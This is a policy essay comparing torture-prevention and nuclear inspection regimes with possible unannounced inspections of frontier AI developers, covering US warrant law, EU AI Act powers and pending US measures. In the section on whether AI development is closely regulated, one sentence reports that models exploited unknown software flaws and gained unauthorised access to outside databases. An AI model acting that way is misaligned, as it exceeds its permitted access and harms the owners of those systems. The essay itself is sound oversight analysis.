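# Unannounced inspection rights and what they could mean for frontier AI developers

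## What an unannounced inspection right is, and who holds one today

An unannounced inspection right is a legal power to enter a site without telling its operators the date or place beforehand, speak privately with people there, and read its records. The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) uses such a right to visit prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals across Europe. A United Nations treaty created a similar system for any state that joins it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, holds a related power to visit nuclear sites at short notice. These arrangements are one possible model for overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

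Surprise matters because people who know when inspectors will come can prepare. Prison staff can move an injured man to another wing, and an engineer can delete a file.

### The parts of the right

An unannounced inspection right has several parts, and a body can hold some without the others. A law or treaty has to settle who may enter, who appoints them, which places they may go to, whether the inspectors or the inspected party choose those places, and how much notice the inspectors must give. In an unannounced inspection, the inspected party learns neither the date nor the place until the inspectors arrive. A short-notice inspection comes with a warning of some hours or a day, which is enough time for some kinds of concealment but not others. A guard can coach a prisoner in an hour, but a technician would struggle to remove every trace of enriched uranium from a workshop in that time.

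Once inside, inspectors may or may not have the right to talk with people without their superiors listening, read files, take measurements, or remove samples. The remaining parts of an inspection right cover who receives the report, whether the public sees it, and what happens to a party that refused entry. A gap in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, free access to a prison is worth little if a guard sits in on every conversation.

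The detention bodies practise preventive visiting, which means they come without a complaint or suspicion and look for conditions that could lead to abuse. In *CPT Modus Operandi* (2002), the lawyer Ursula Kriebaum pointed out that the CPT needs neither a petition nor reliable information about violations to act. She also asserted that the mere possibility of a visit "unquestionably" had a preventive effect, a claim that Richard Carver and Lisa Handley later tested with data.

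Police who search premises in a criminal case generally need a suspicion and often a judge's warrant. The warrant limits what they may look for, and their findings go to a prosecutor. The CPT, by contrast, describes itself as "not an investigative body" and says its aim is to protect detainees, not to condemn states.

Unlike an inspection, an audit that a company commissions is under the company's control. The company picks the auditor, agrees the scope and date, pays for the work and usually decides who reads the result. Continuous monitoring uses cameras, seals or resident observers to watch one place day after day, while an unannounced inspection happens at a moment the inspected party could not foresee. The IAEA uses both monitoring and inspections. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium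 opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies resemble monitors more than inspectors.

### The European committee

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members had banned torture in the European Convention on Human Rights, but enforcement relied on complaints from people who said they were victims. In 1983 the Council's assembly recommended a draft treaty, written by the International Commission of Jurists and the Swiss Committee against Torture, that would have experts visit places of detention without waiting for a complaint. The CPT's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002), an edition of the treaty with its explanatory report, describes this history. The treaty opened for signature in November 1987 and came into force in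 1989.

Each member state has one seat on the committee. The members are lawyers, doctors and specialists in prisons or policing. They serve in their own capacity and do not visit the state for which they were elected. The committee must tell a government that it intends to visit, but it may then go to any place of detention at any time, without saying in advance which one or when. Delegates may move around inside without restriction, interview detainees in private and talk with anyone else who can supply relevant information.

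A government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances and on listed grounds, such as national defence or an urgent interrogation in progress. It must then work out with the committee how the visit can go ahead. The committee sends its findings to the government in confidence and publishes them when the government asks. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote of its members, which is the harshest penalty the treaty provides.

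All 46 Council of Europe members are parties to the treaty, and any party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. Russia, which had remained a party after it ceased to be a member in 2022, withdrew with effect from 1 November 2026. The committee visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021 and sent it 27 reports, four of which Russia allowed to be published, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026). The committee's president wrote that no independent outside body now monitors detention in the country.

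A "visit" in the committee's statistics is a trip to a country, often lasting a week or two, with stops at several sites. In 2025 the committee made 22 visits to 20 countries, more visits than in any earlier year, and spent 208 days on them. Eight were periodic visits, which each state receives in rotation, and 14 were ad hoc visits in response to particular problems. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe's Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)* gives the number of places visited as 182, including 74 prisons and 69 police stations.

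Extra money from member states paid for four of the 22 visits, and the pace has since dropped. The CPT's *Preventing torture in Europe* (2026) records 13 visits by 4 November 2026. The committee says it makes a periodic visit to each state about every four years, but at eight periodic visits a year, visiting all 46 states takes nearly six years.

### The United Nations protocol

Costa Rica had proposed a worldwide version by the start of the 1980s, but the UN General Assembly did not adopt one until December 2002. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT) came into force in 2006. Like the European system, it was meant to add regular visits to an existing legal ban. It has an international visiting body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT), which now has 25 independent experts. It also adds a second layer to the European design by requiring each state that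 joins to set up its own visiting body, a national preventive mechanism (NPM), within a year.

Under the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002), the SPT chooses which places it visits and whom it interviews. It may speak in private with detainees and anyone else it believes can help, including staff. Officials may not punish people for what they told the inspectors, "whether true or false", so people don't have to prove their claims to be protected. The protocol also covers privately run places of detention, so there is some precedent for inspectors entering company premises.

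Under the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, states may postpone a visit by the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT) to a particular place only for urgent reasons that temporarily prevent it. A declared state of emergency is not enough in itself. National preventive mechanisms (NPMs) have much the same powers of access and interview, and the protocol gives states no grounds for objecting to their visits.

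The SPT tells states about its programme in advance, but *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*, a UN press release carried by Scoop, describes its visits to police stations, prisons and other sites as unannounced. As in the European system, the state knows that a delegation is coming but not which sites it will visit. The NPMs come closer to full surprise, since they are already in the country and the protocol does not require them to notify anyone.

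Bangladesh and Colombia brought the number of participating states to 96, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. The SPT visited eight countries in 2024 (UN Geneva, 2025). It planned to visit eight more in 2025 but made only four of those trips, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, because the United Nations was short of cash. On those trips, its members visited more than 100 places of detention and interviewed more than 900 people, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026).

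At four countries a year, the SPT would need 24 years to visit every participating state once. The system therefore relies heavily on the NPMs, which are uneven. Five new ones were set up in 2025, but the SPT complained that many states were making no effort to establish theirs.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, whose Statute came into force in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons through safeguards, which consist of accounting, monitoring and inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find.

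For decades, nuclear inspectors could visit only certain areas of declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had built undeclared nuclear facilities. In 1992, the IAEA discovered that North Korea had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and had hidden this while inspectors were present. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) recounts, these two failures led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go.

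The Protocol's main tool is complementary access, a right to visit places beyond the routine inspection points. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice and sometimes two hours', so this is a short-notice right under the definitions above. They may examine records, look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and apply seals. Unlike the detention treaties, the list does not include interviews, because uranium leaves physical traces, whereas the best evidence of ill-treatment is often the prisoner's own account.

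By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2025). Guinea and Somalia have since added theirs (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

The totals include the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whose protocols differ from the standard text. The American protocol excludes activities of direct significance for national security, and the Russian and Chinese protocols give inspectors no physical access to any facility. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so the nuclear precedent is weakest in the countries where an AI inspectorate would do most of its work.

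Xinhua reports nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states for 2025. That total does not show how often inspectors arrived at short notice. It is also not directly comparable with the CPT's 22 visits, because each of those covered about eight places on average.

A state that keeps inspectors out has to answer to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council. In a document before the Board in June 2026, the IAEA (2026) recorded that inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to uranium that Iran had earlier declared.

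The table sets the three regimes against the parts of the right.

| Part of the right | CPT | OPCAT (SPT and NPMs) | IAEA with Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Elected independent experts | UN experts; national visiting bodies | Agency inspectors |
| Which places | Wherever a public authority detains people | Public and private places of detention | Nuclear sites and related locations |
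| Notice | Country told, sites not | SPT as CPT; NPMs need give none | Usually 24 hours, sometimes two |
| Private interviews | Yes | Yes, staff included | Not on the list |
| Records | What the task requires | All on treatment and conditions | Yes |
| Measurement or sampling | Not in the treaty | Not in the treaty | Samples, radiation readings, seals |
| Reporting | Confidential unless the state agrees | SPT as CPT; NPMs' annual reports public | To the Board |
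| After a refusal | Public statement | Public statement, for the SPT | Board, then possibly Security Council |

The detention bodies have strong powers to interview people but no treaty right to take samples. The IAEA is in nearly the opposite position, with strong powers to take samples but limited powers to interview. An inspectorate at an AI developer would need both powers, because some of the evidence is what people know and some is stored on machines.

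### What an AI developer consists of

The researchers, engineers, security staff and managers who work in a developer's offices know what the company planned, which tests worried them and which ones they skipped. Their code includes the programs that prepare data, train models and test them. Computers automatically keep logs that record which jobs ran, on which machines, who started them, and what a model did when someone used it. An inspector can read code and logs from a desk in the office, but the files are usually stored elsewhere, and an employee with the right permissions may be able to alter them.

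Most of the computing happens in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. Developers often rent this capacity from other companies, so the firm under inspection may not control access to the building. A right that covered only the developer's own premises would not extend to rented data centres. Detention inspectors have faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. When the CPT visited Liechtenstein in April 2025, it also went to prisons in Austria and Switzerland to interview people sentenced by Liechtenstein's courts, which it could do because those two countries belong to the same treaty.

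A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often lasts weeks or months on many thousands of chips. It produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the copy can leave a building over a network cable. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. An inspector could use a series of checkpoints to see how a model's abilities changed during training, if nobody had deleted them.

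Some models never reach the public, and others do so only months after staff start using them. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, whether or not the model is ever released. Outsiders who test a released model see how one finished version responds to their prompts with the company's filters in place. They cannot learn from these tests what other models staff are training or using, who can copy the weights, or which worrying results the company recorded but did not disclose.

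## Obtaining the legal power to enter

An inspector needs legal authority to enter an AI company's offices. That authority can come from a treaty, a domestic statute or a contract with the company, and the choice of source affects whom the authority binds and who can take it away.

### Treaty, statute and contract

Under a treaty, a state agrees to let an outside body in. This suits prisons because the state usually runs them and can order the governor to admit inspectors. AI developers are private companies, and a treaty will generally not oblige them to admit anyone until the state has also passed a law. Treaties are also slow. The European treaty on torture prevention took six years to get from proposal to entry into force, and the UN protocol took about 25. However, a treaty can admit international inspectors on the same terms in many countries. No treaty in force gives inspectors a right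 to enter an AI developer's premises, although several proposals would create one.

A statute binds the company directly, and courts can enforce it with orders and fines. The power to enter generally stops at the border, though. A European regulator can fine an American developer that sells in Europe, but it cannot enter a data centre in Texas. A statute must also comply with the constitution of the country that passes it, which seriously constrains inspections in the United States.

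A contract is the quickest route, and it can cover whatever the two sides agree to, including unreleased models. The US government already has such agreements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and that it had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some developers also consent to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The weakness of a contract is that the company negotiates the scope and can decline to renew, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to agree to unannounced inspections.

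### Business premises and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause", which in a criminal case means specific grounds to suspect an offence. In 1967 the Supreme Court decided the cases of a San Francisco tenant who had turned away a housing inspector (*Camara v. Municipal Court*) and a Seattle warehouse owner who had turned away a fire inspector (*See v. Seattle*). It ruled that officials generally need a warrant for such inspections if the occupier refuses entry, and that the rule protects businesses as well as homes.

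In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the part of a federal statute allowing workplace safety inspectors to enter without a warrant was unconstitutional. On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, arrived unannounced at a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Nobody had complained about the firm; OSHA's selection process had picked it. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant and, since he did not, refused to let him in.

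The government had argued that a warrant requirement would destroy the surprise, because an owner could refuse entry and then correct or disguise small hazards while the inspector went to court. The Court was unconvinced because it expected most businesses to consent. It also said that an inspector who was refused entry could seek a warrant *ex parte* (with only the government appearing before the judge) and then return without further notice.

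Such a warrant is also easier to get than a criminal one, because the agency does not have to suspect anybody of breaking the law. Instead, it can show the judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the spread of employees across industries and how often it wants to inspect each type of business. If American inspectors had to show grounds for suspicion every time, they could investigate AI developers they suspected but could not make routine preventive visits.

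Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution requires probable cause for every warrant and that routine inspections by definition have none, so the sensible course was to treat them as reasonable without a warrant. As his argument shows, the rule is odd because the judge who signs an inspection warrant is mostly checking how the agency chose the site.

### How a warrant can preserve surprise

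If inspectors ask for consent first and go to court only after a refusal, the company knows they are interested before they have the legal power to enter. In Barlow's case, the government waited three months before it went to court, and it told him about the proceedings. It presented the resulting order on 5 January 1976, nearly four months after the first visit, which would have been enough time for a small firm to rewire the building.

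If inspectors obtain a warrant before their first visit, the company learns of it when they arrive. OSHA once instructed its staff to get a warrant in advance when they expected a refusal. The Supreme Court noted in *Barlow's* that this instruction was in the agency's 1972 manual but no longer in the edition current in late 1977.

The Supreme Court considered surprise inspections again in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four because owners could not take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The city argued that delay would let hotels falsify their registers. The Court replied that police could still make surprise inspections with an *ex parte* warrant,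 and that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing.

An officer can easily guard a register that is a book or a computer behind a reception desk. But a developer's logs may be in a rented data centre in another state and accessible to dozens of employees over the network, so an officer in the lobby could not stop anyone from deleting them. An AI inspectorate would therefore do better to get its warrant before the first visit, and to ask the judge for an order that forbids deletion from the moment the inspectors present it.

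The *Patel* ruling also allows a lighter tool, the administrative subpoena. An agency can issue this written demand for records itself, and the recipient can challenge it before complying. A subpoena may be enough for old documents that the company cannot easily alter. But it gives the company notice, so it is a poor way to obtain logs or checkpoints that somebody might delete.

A warrant has to limit what inspectors can examine, and the Supreme Court said in *Barlow's* that care over scope is particularly important where documents are involved. It rejected the government's claim that inspectors could read any record "directly related to the purpose of the inspection" without a warrant. An application to inspect an AI developer would have to name categories of material, such as the job logs for a certain period, the test results for models in internal use and the list of people able to copy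 the weights. A request for everything that bears on safety would invite a challenge, and the inspection could no longer be a surprise by the time the challenge was resolved.

### Whether AI development is "closely regulated"

The Court has exempted a few "closely regulated" industries from the warrant requirement, reasoning that anyone who goes into such a business expects inspections. By the time of *Patel*, it had recognised four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. If the Court added AI development, Congress could let inspectors enter without a warrant.

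The Supreme Court set out the test in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case in which police inspecting a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant had found stolen vehicles. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and inspections without warrants must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling the owner that inspections will happen and for what purpose, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. The Court upheld the junkyard law, writing that "surprise is crucial" for the scheme to work because stolen cars and parts move through a yard quickly.

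A new industry can qualify for warrantless inspection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the owner of a Wisconsin stone quarry objected that federal inspectors had been visiting quarries only since 1966, too short a time for a tradition of regulation. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it would mean that emerging industries "such as the nuclear power industry" could never be subject to warrantless searches, however carefully Congress designed the programme. This is the most helpful passage in the case law for anyone who wants warrantless inspection of AI developers. Justice Stewart complained in dissent that Congress could now call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and send inspectors in without warrants.

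The mining statute, however, was much more detailed than any American AI law. It set binding safety standards, required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and banned advance notice of inspections. It also banned forced entry. Inspectors who were refused entry had to ask a court for an injunction, and the owner could raise trade secrets or other privacy concerns there. The statute also applied to an industry with a long record of deaths and injuries.

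AI development has some of these features. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, few enough for Congress to write rules specifically for them. The danger is also becoming easier to document. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI law, noted that models had already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A court would probably accept that the government has a substantial interest.

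The other conditions are harder to meet. Current state laws let developers write their own safety frameworks, whereas mine operators had to follow standards set by the government. Nothing in those laws would lead a developer to expect periodic visits from officials. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserted that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, such federal pressure outside any statute makes the industry less like mining in the Court's sense, because the exception depends on rules that the owner can know in advance.

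Necessity would also be hard to show, especially with so few firms. Even monthly visits to ten developers would require only 120 warrants a year, so an inspectorate would struggle to argue that going to a judge was impracticable. In *Patel*, the Court quickly dismissed a similar complaint about some 2,000 hotels. In *Opinion analysis*, Little read that decision as restricting the exception more generally.

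AI development would probably not count as closely regulated today. It might if Congress passed something like the mining law, but a statute that relied on warrants would be legally safer and would preserve most of the surprise. A state might have to rely on warrants because of its own constitution. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott*, five years after the Supreme Court decided *Burger*.

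Inspections can come as a surprise and still have the regularity that the Supreme Court wants. In *Dewey*, the Court warned that warrantless inspections may be objectionable if they are so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that the owner has no real expectation of them. The mining law addressed this by setting how often inspectors came but not the day. For mines that produced explosive gases, it required visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days. An AI statute could do the same by requiring, say, three visits a year to every covered developer, on dates that only the inspectorate knows.

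### A treaty right in American law

The United States has already had to apply these rules to an international inspection right. In 2006, Congress passed a statute governing how IAEA inspectors could enter American premises under the Additional Protocol. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires federal officials to first seek the consent of whoever runs the site, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then go to a judge *ex parte*, without the operator taking part.

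The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government confirms under oath that the Protocol covers the site, lists the areas and documents involved, and gives the visit's start time and expected length. In the same sworn statement, the government must also show either probable cause to believe that the site's declarations are wrong or incomplete, or that the site was selected under a general plan with neutral criteria. The second option follows *Barlow's*. The U.S. Code sets the same sequence of seeking consent and then an *ex parte* warrant for routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

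For visits at two hours' notice or less, the statute lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress thereby left the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional. A company that turned inspectors away could argue that it was not closely regulated and that they therefore needed a warrant, and the two hours would pass long before a court ruled.

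A U.S. statute, 22 USC 8122, also reduces surprise by requiring the government to give the site's owner or operator written notice as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for access. The notice must state the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the site, what the inspectors will do, when they expect to begin and who they are. A developer that received such a notice would know which files mattered before the inspectors arrived.

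The same section bars inspectors from research data and personnel data unless the Protocol itself requires access. At a nuclear site this protects secrets without hindering inspectors much, because they are mainly looking for nuclear material. An AI statute that copied the clause would leave its inspectors very little to inspect, because research data is most of what an AI developer has. The penalty would also need to change. Wilfully blocking access carries a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, and a company that spends billions on computing could pay that indefinitely.

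The legal structure does carry over. An international body could choose an AI site under an agreed plan, a federal official could ask a judge for a warrant to inspect it, and both could arrive together with the warrant. Congress would only have to leave out the advance notice to the company.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of the rules for general-purpose AI models, which include every frontier model on the European market. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

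Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

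These powers give the Commission extensive access to a model, but neither article lets officials enter a building. The Commission has to ask, and the provider has until the deadline to prepare its answer. The drafters had an obvious alternative in competition law, which already lets the Commission inspect company offices unannounced.

Other parts of EU product law allow unannounced on-site inspections. Regulation 2019/1020, which governs checks on goods sold in the EU, requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to inspect without warning and to enter business premises. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot, and lets authorities conduct some inspections remotely. Article 60 of the Act separately provides for unannounced inspections, remote or on site, of companies testing high-risk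 AI systems in real-world conditions.

Frontier developers usually sell systems as well as models, which gives the Commission's AI Office an indirect route to inspection. Where one company makes both the model and the system built on it, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the system. On a plain reading, the AI Office could use those powers to inspect a developer's European office while checking whether its chatbot complied. It could not use them for a model being trained or run only inside the company, because no product would yet be on the market. It also could not enter the American premises where the training staff mostly work.

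The amendments that the Commission proposed in its November 2025 digital omnibus package would have strengthened the AI Office's role over systems built on a provider's own model, but they did not include a right of entry for the models themselves. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to implementing rules, but such rules cannot create a power that the act does not contain.

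### American AI law in December 2026

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Both laws let the developer decide whether to use an outside evaluator. California requires only that it disclose whether it used one, and CSIS found the same rule in the final New York text.

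The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois's SB 315 does require third-party evaluation. None of the measures that CSIS found in the three laws lets officials enter a developer's premises, and the fight over outside evaluation suggests that such a power would be hard to pass.

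Ziosi and colleagues describe the California model as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and enables government to verify their claims. That verification depends heavily on what companies write down and choose to disclose. A state official who doubted a published framework could ask questions and, if the law was broken, take the company to court, but could not enter its premises to check.

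The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would go further on audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an independent compliance audit every year. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". Developers that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

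The right to see records "at any time" comes closer to an unannounced inspection than anything else in these American measures, but it would belong to a firm that the developer had hired. The summary mentions no right for assessors to walk through a data centre or interview staff in private, and no right for government officials to enter at all.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, yet it would not give the Secretary power to send anyone to inspect the model. The evidence would have to come from incident reports, the company or its assessor, which would have 72 hours to refer a model it judged to pose such a risk. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing, independent verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Developers would surely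 argue that this ruled out a state inspectorate.

The White House accord of September 2026 has less legal force but is moving faster. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary. Each company commissions its own audit, with a government deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit.

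| Measure | Status | Documents | Outside audit or evaluation | Entry by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | On request, with access to the model and source code | Commission can appoint experts | No; possible for systems built on the models |
| California SB 53 | Law | Published framework, incident reports | Optional | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Published framework, incident reports | Optional | No |
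| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Published framework | Required | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Published framework, incident reports | Yearly audit; licensed assessor for the largest firms | None in the sponsor's summary |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Roadmap for technical controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No |

ARI's blueprint comes closer to an inspectorate than anything in the table. It would have government examiners check each developer's safety practices, like the standing teams that the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. It would cover only developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examiners would rely mainly on scheduled reviews, but an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an additional for-cause examination.

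In the mining case, the Supreme Court also looked for binding federal standards and regular examinations, so a law like this would strengthen the argument that AI development is closely regulated. ARI would still need to add unannounced visits, because its scheduled reviews give a developer time to prepare and an examination for cause happens only after somebody has noticed a problem.

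## Choosing the moment: notice, random selection and leaks

Inspectors with a legal right to enter still have to decide when to arrive and how much warning to give. Existing treaties allow less surprise than the term "unannounced inspection" suggests, because inspectors also need the host government's cooperation.

### What the rules say about notice

The European treaty sets no minimum period between the CPT's notification to a government and the visit. According to the explanatory report that the CPT prints with the treaty, a visit may begin immediately after notification in exceptional situations, but the committee should generally give the state reasonable time to prepare. The committee should also give the date, the place of arrival and the establishments it intends to visit, although delegates may add others once they are in the country.

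The committee has released this information in stages. Kriebaum described the sequence for periodic visits as it stood in 2002. The committee first published the names of the countries it would visit the following year. About two weeks before a visit, it gave the government the starting date, the probable length and the names of the delegation. A few days before, it sent a provisional list of places. The delegation usually also visited police stations, airport transit areas and other small sites without warning. Ad hoc visits came at much shorter notice. The committee still names countries early. The Council of Europe has announced periodic visits in 2027 to Albania, Andorra, Croatia, Iceland, Latvia, Slovakia, Switzerland and Türkiye.

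The United Nations protocol requires the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT) to notify states of its programme but never uses the term "unannounced visits". According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Should NPMs conduct both announced and unannounced visits?*, the articles on access imply a power to visit without warning. In its guidelines, the SPT explicitly tells states to allow the national bodies to make unannounced visits to all places of detention at all times.

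Visits by the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT) itself are more predictable. Under the *Guidelines of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2015), it publishes its programme of countries, and it publishes the dates of each visit a week after telling the state. According to the SPT's *Summary record of the first part (public) of the 9th meeting* (2024), its chair told governments in February 2024 that it had a mandate for unannounced visits but was also committed to an eight-year cycle, which made it easier for states to cooperate. A state that has just had a visit can therefore be fairly confident that it will not have another for years.

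Some notice also helps inspectors. A prison director who expects them can have staff available and information ready. The Association for the Prevention of Torture notes that visiting bodies sometimes announce a visit some weeks ahead without giving the exact date. But it recommends that visits to police stations usually be unannounced, because the risk of ill-treatment is greatest there and officers could move or hide a detainee.

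The nuclear rules are more exact. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) sets notice periods in paragraphs 83 and 84, and the Additional Protocol adds its own.

| Kind of nuclear inspection | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine, at reactors and most other facilities | One week |
| Routine, at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at sealed stores of either | 24 hours |
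| Routine, the randomly chosen portion under paragraph 84 | None |
| Special, when the state's information is inadequate | None fixed; the IAEA must consult the state first |
| Complementary access, in most cases | 24 hours |
| Complementary access to another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

Paragraph 83 requires the IAEA to name the inspectors, the facilities and the period of the visit in advance. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides, quotes it under the heading "Inspections are hardly 'surprising'", which is a fair description of that paragraph. But paragraph 84 lets the agency carry out a portion of its routine inspections without any notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". It can do this only at facilities with more than five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material, a unit that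 adjusts weight for the type of material and its enrichment. The IAEA must also take account of the operator's plans and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect.

*The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) traced the two-hour rule to Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had run undeclared nuclear installations almost next door to a reactor that the IAEA inspected. Under the Protocol, inspectors at such a reactor could ask to see the neighbouring building and be inside it two hours later. At places without nuclear material, such as a factory for enrichment equipment, the IAEA must normally let the state explain a discrepancy before it asks for access. It can ask for access immediately if waiting for an explanation would give the state time to remove evidence.

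### How long it takes to hide the evidence

An inspectorate should give less notice than the inspected party would need to hide what the inspectors are looking for. The CPT's practice follows this principle. Kriebaum explained that a few days was too little time for a prison to substantially change its physical conditions or daily regime, so the committee could name prisons in advance. A police station can change much faster, so it was more likely to get no warning.

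The Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran shows how long nuclear evidence can survive. In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges there, but denied using any nuclear material at the site. The IAEA asked to take samples, but Iran did not allow this until August. By then, Iran had renovated the premises so extensively that the agency warned the work might affect the results. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared material. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

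Months of delay and a renovation had not removed the traces, so 24 hours' notice would have made little difference to the sampling. But finding the particles did not establish where they came from. Later analysis suggested that most of the highly enriched ones had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad.

Much of the evidence at an AI developer, such as model weights, is easier to remove. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which can be copied in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. A developer could send the weights elsewhere and delete the original before inspectors had finished signing in.

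| Target | Time needed to hide it | What surprise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power equipment | Days or more to move in quantity | Little; a day's notice is short enough |
| A running job | Seconds to stop | Little, unless a record of the job survives |
| Model weights | About 13 minutes to copy one terabyte at 10 gigabits a second | Some chance of finding an undeclared copy, but no proof that others do not exist |
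| Logs | Seconds to delete, unless preserved elsewhere | Little on its own; a lot if someone else holds a copy |

An inspectorate that wants to count chips can therefore give a day's notice. It needs surprise for anything that could be hidden or changed within about a day, but not in the few minutes it takes inspectors to walk in from reception. For example, staff might be using an undeclared model at their desks, or a few servers might be small enough to take away in a van. With a day's warning, managers could also agree on what employees should tell the inspectors.

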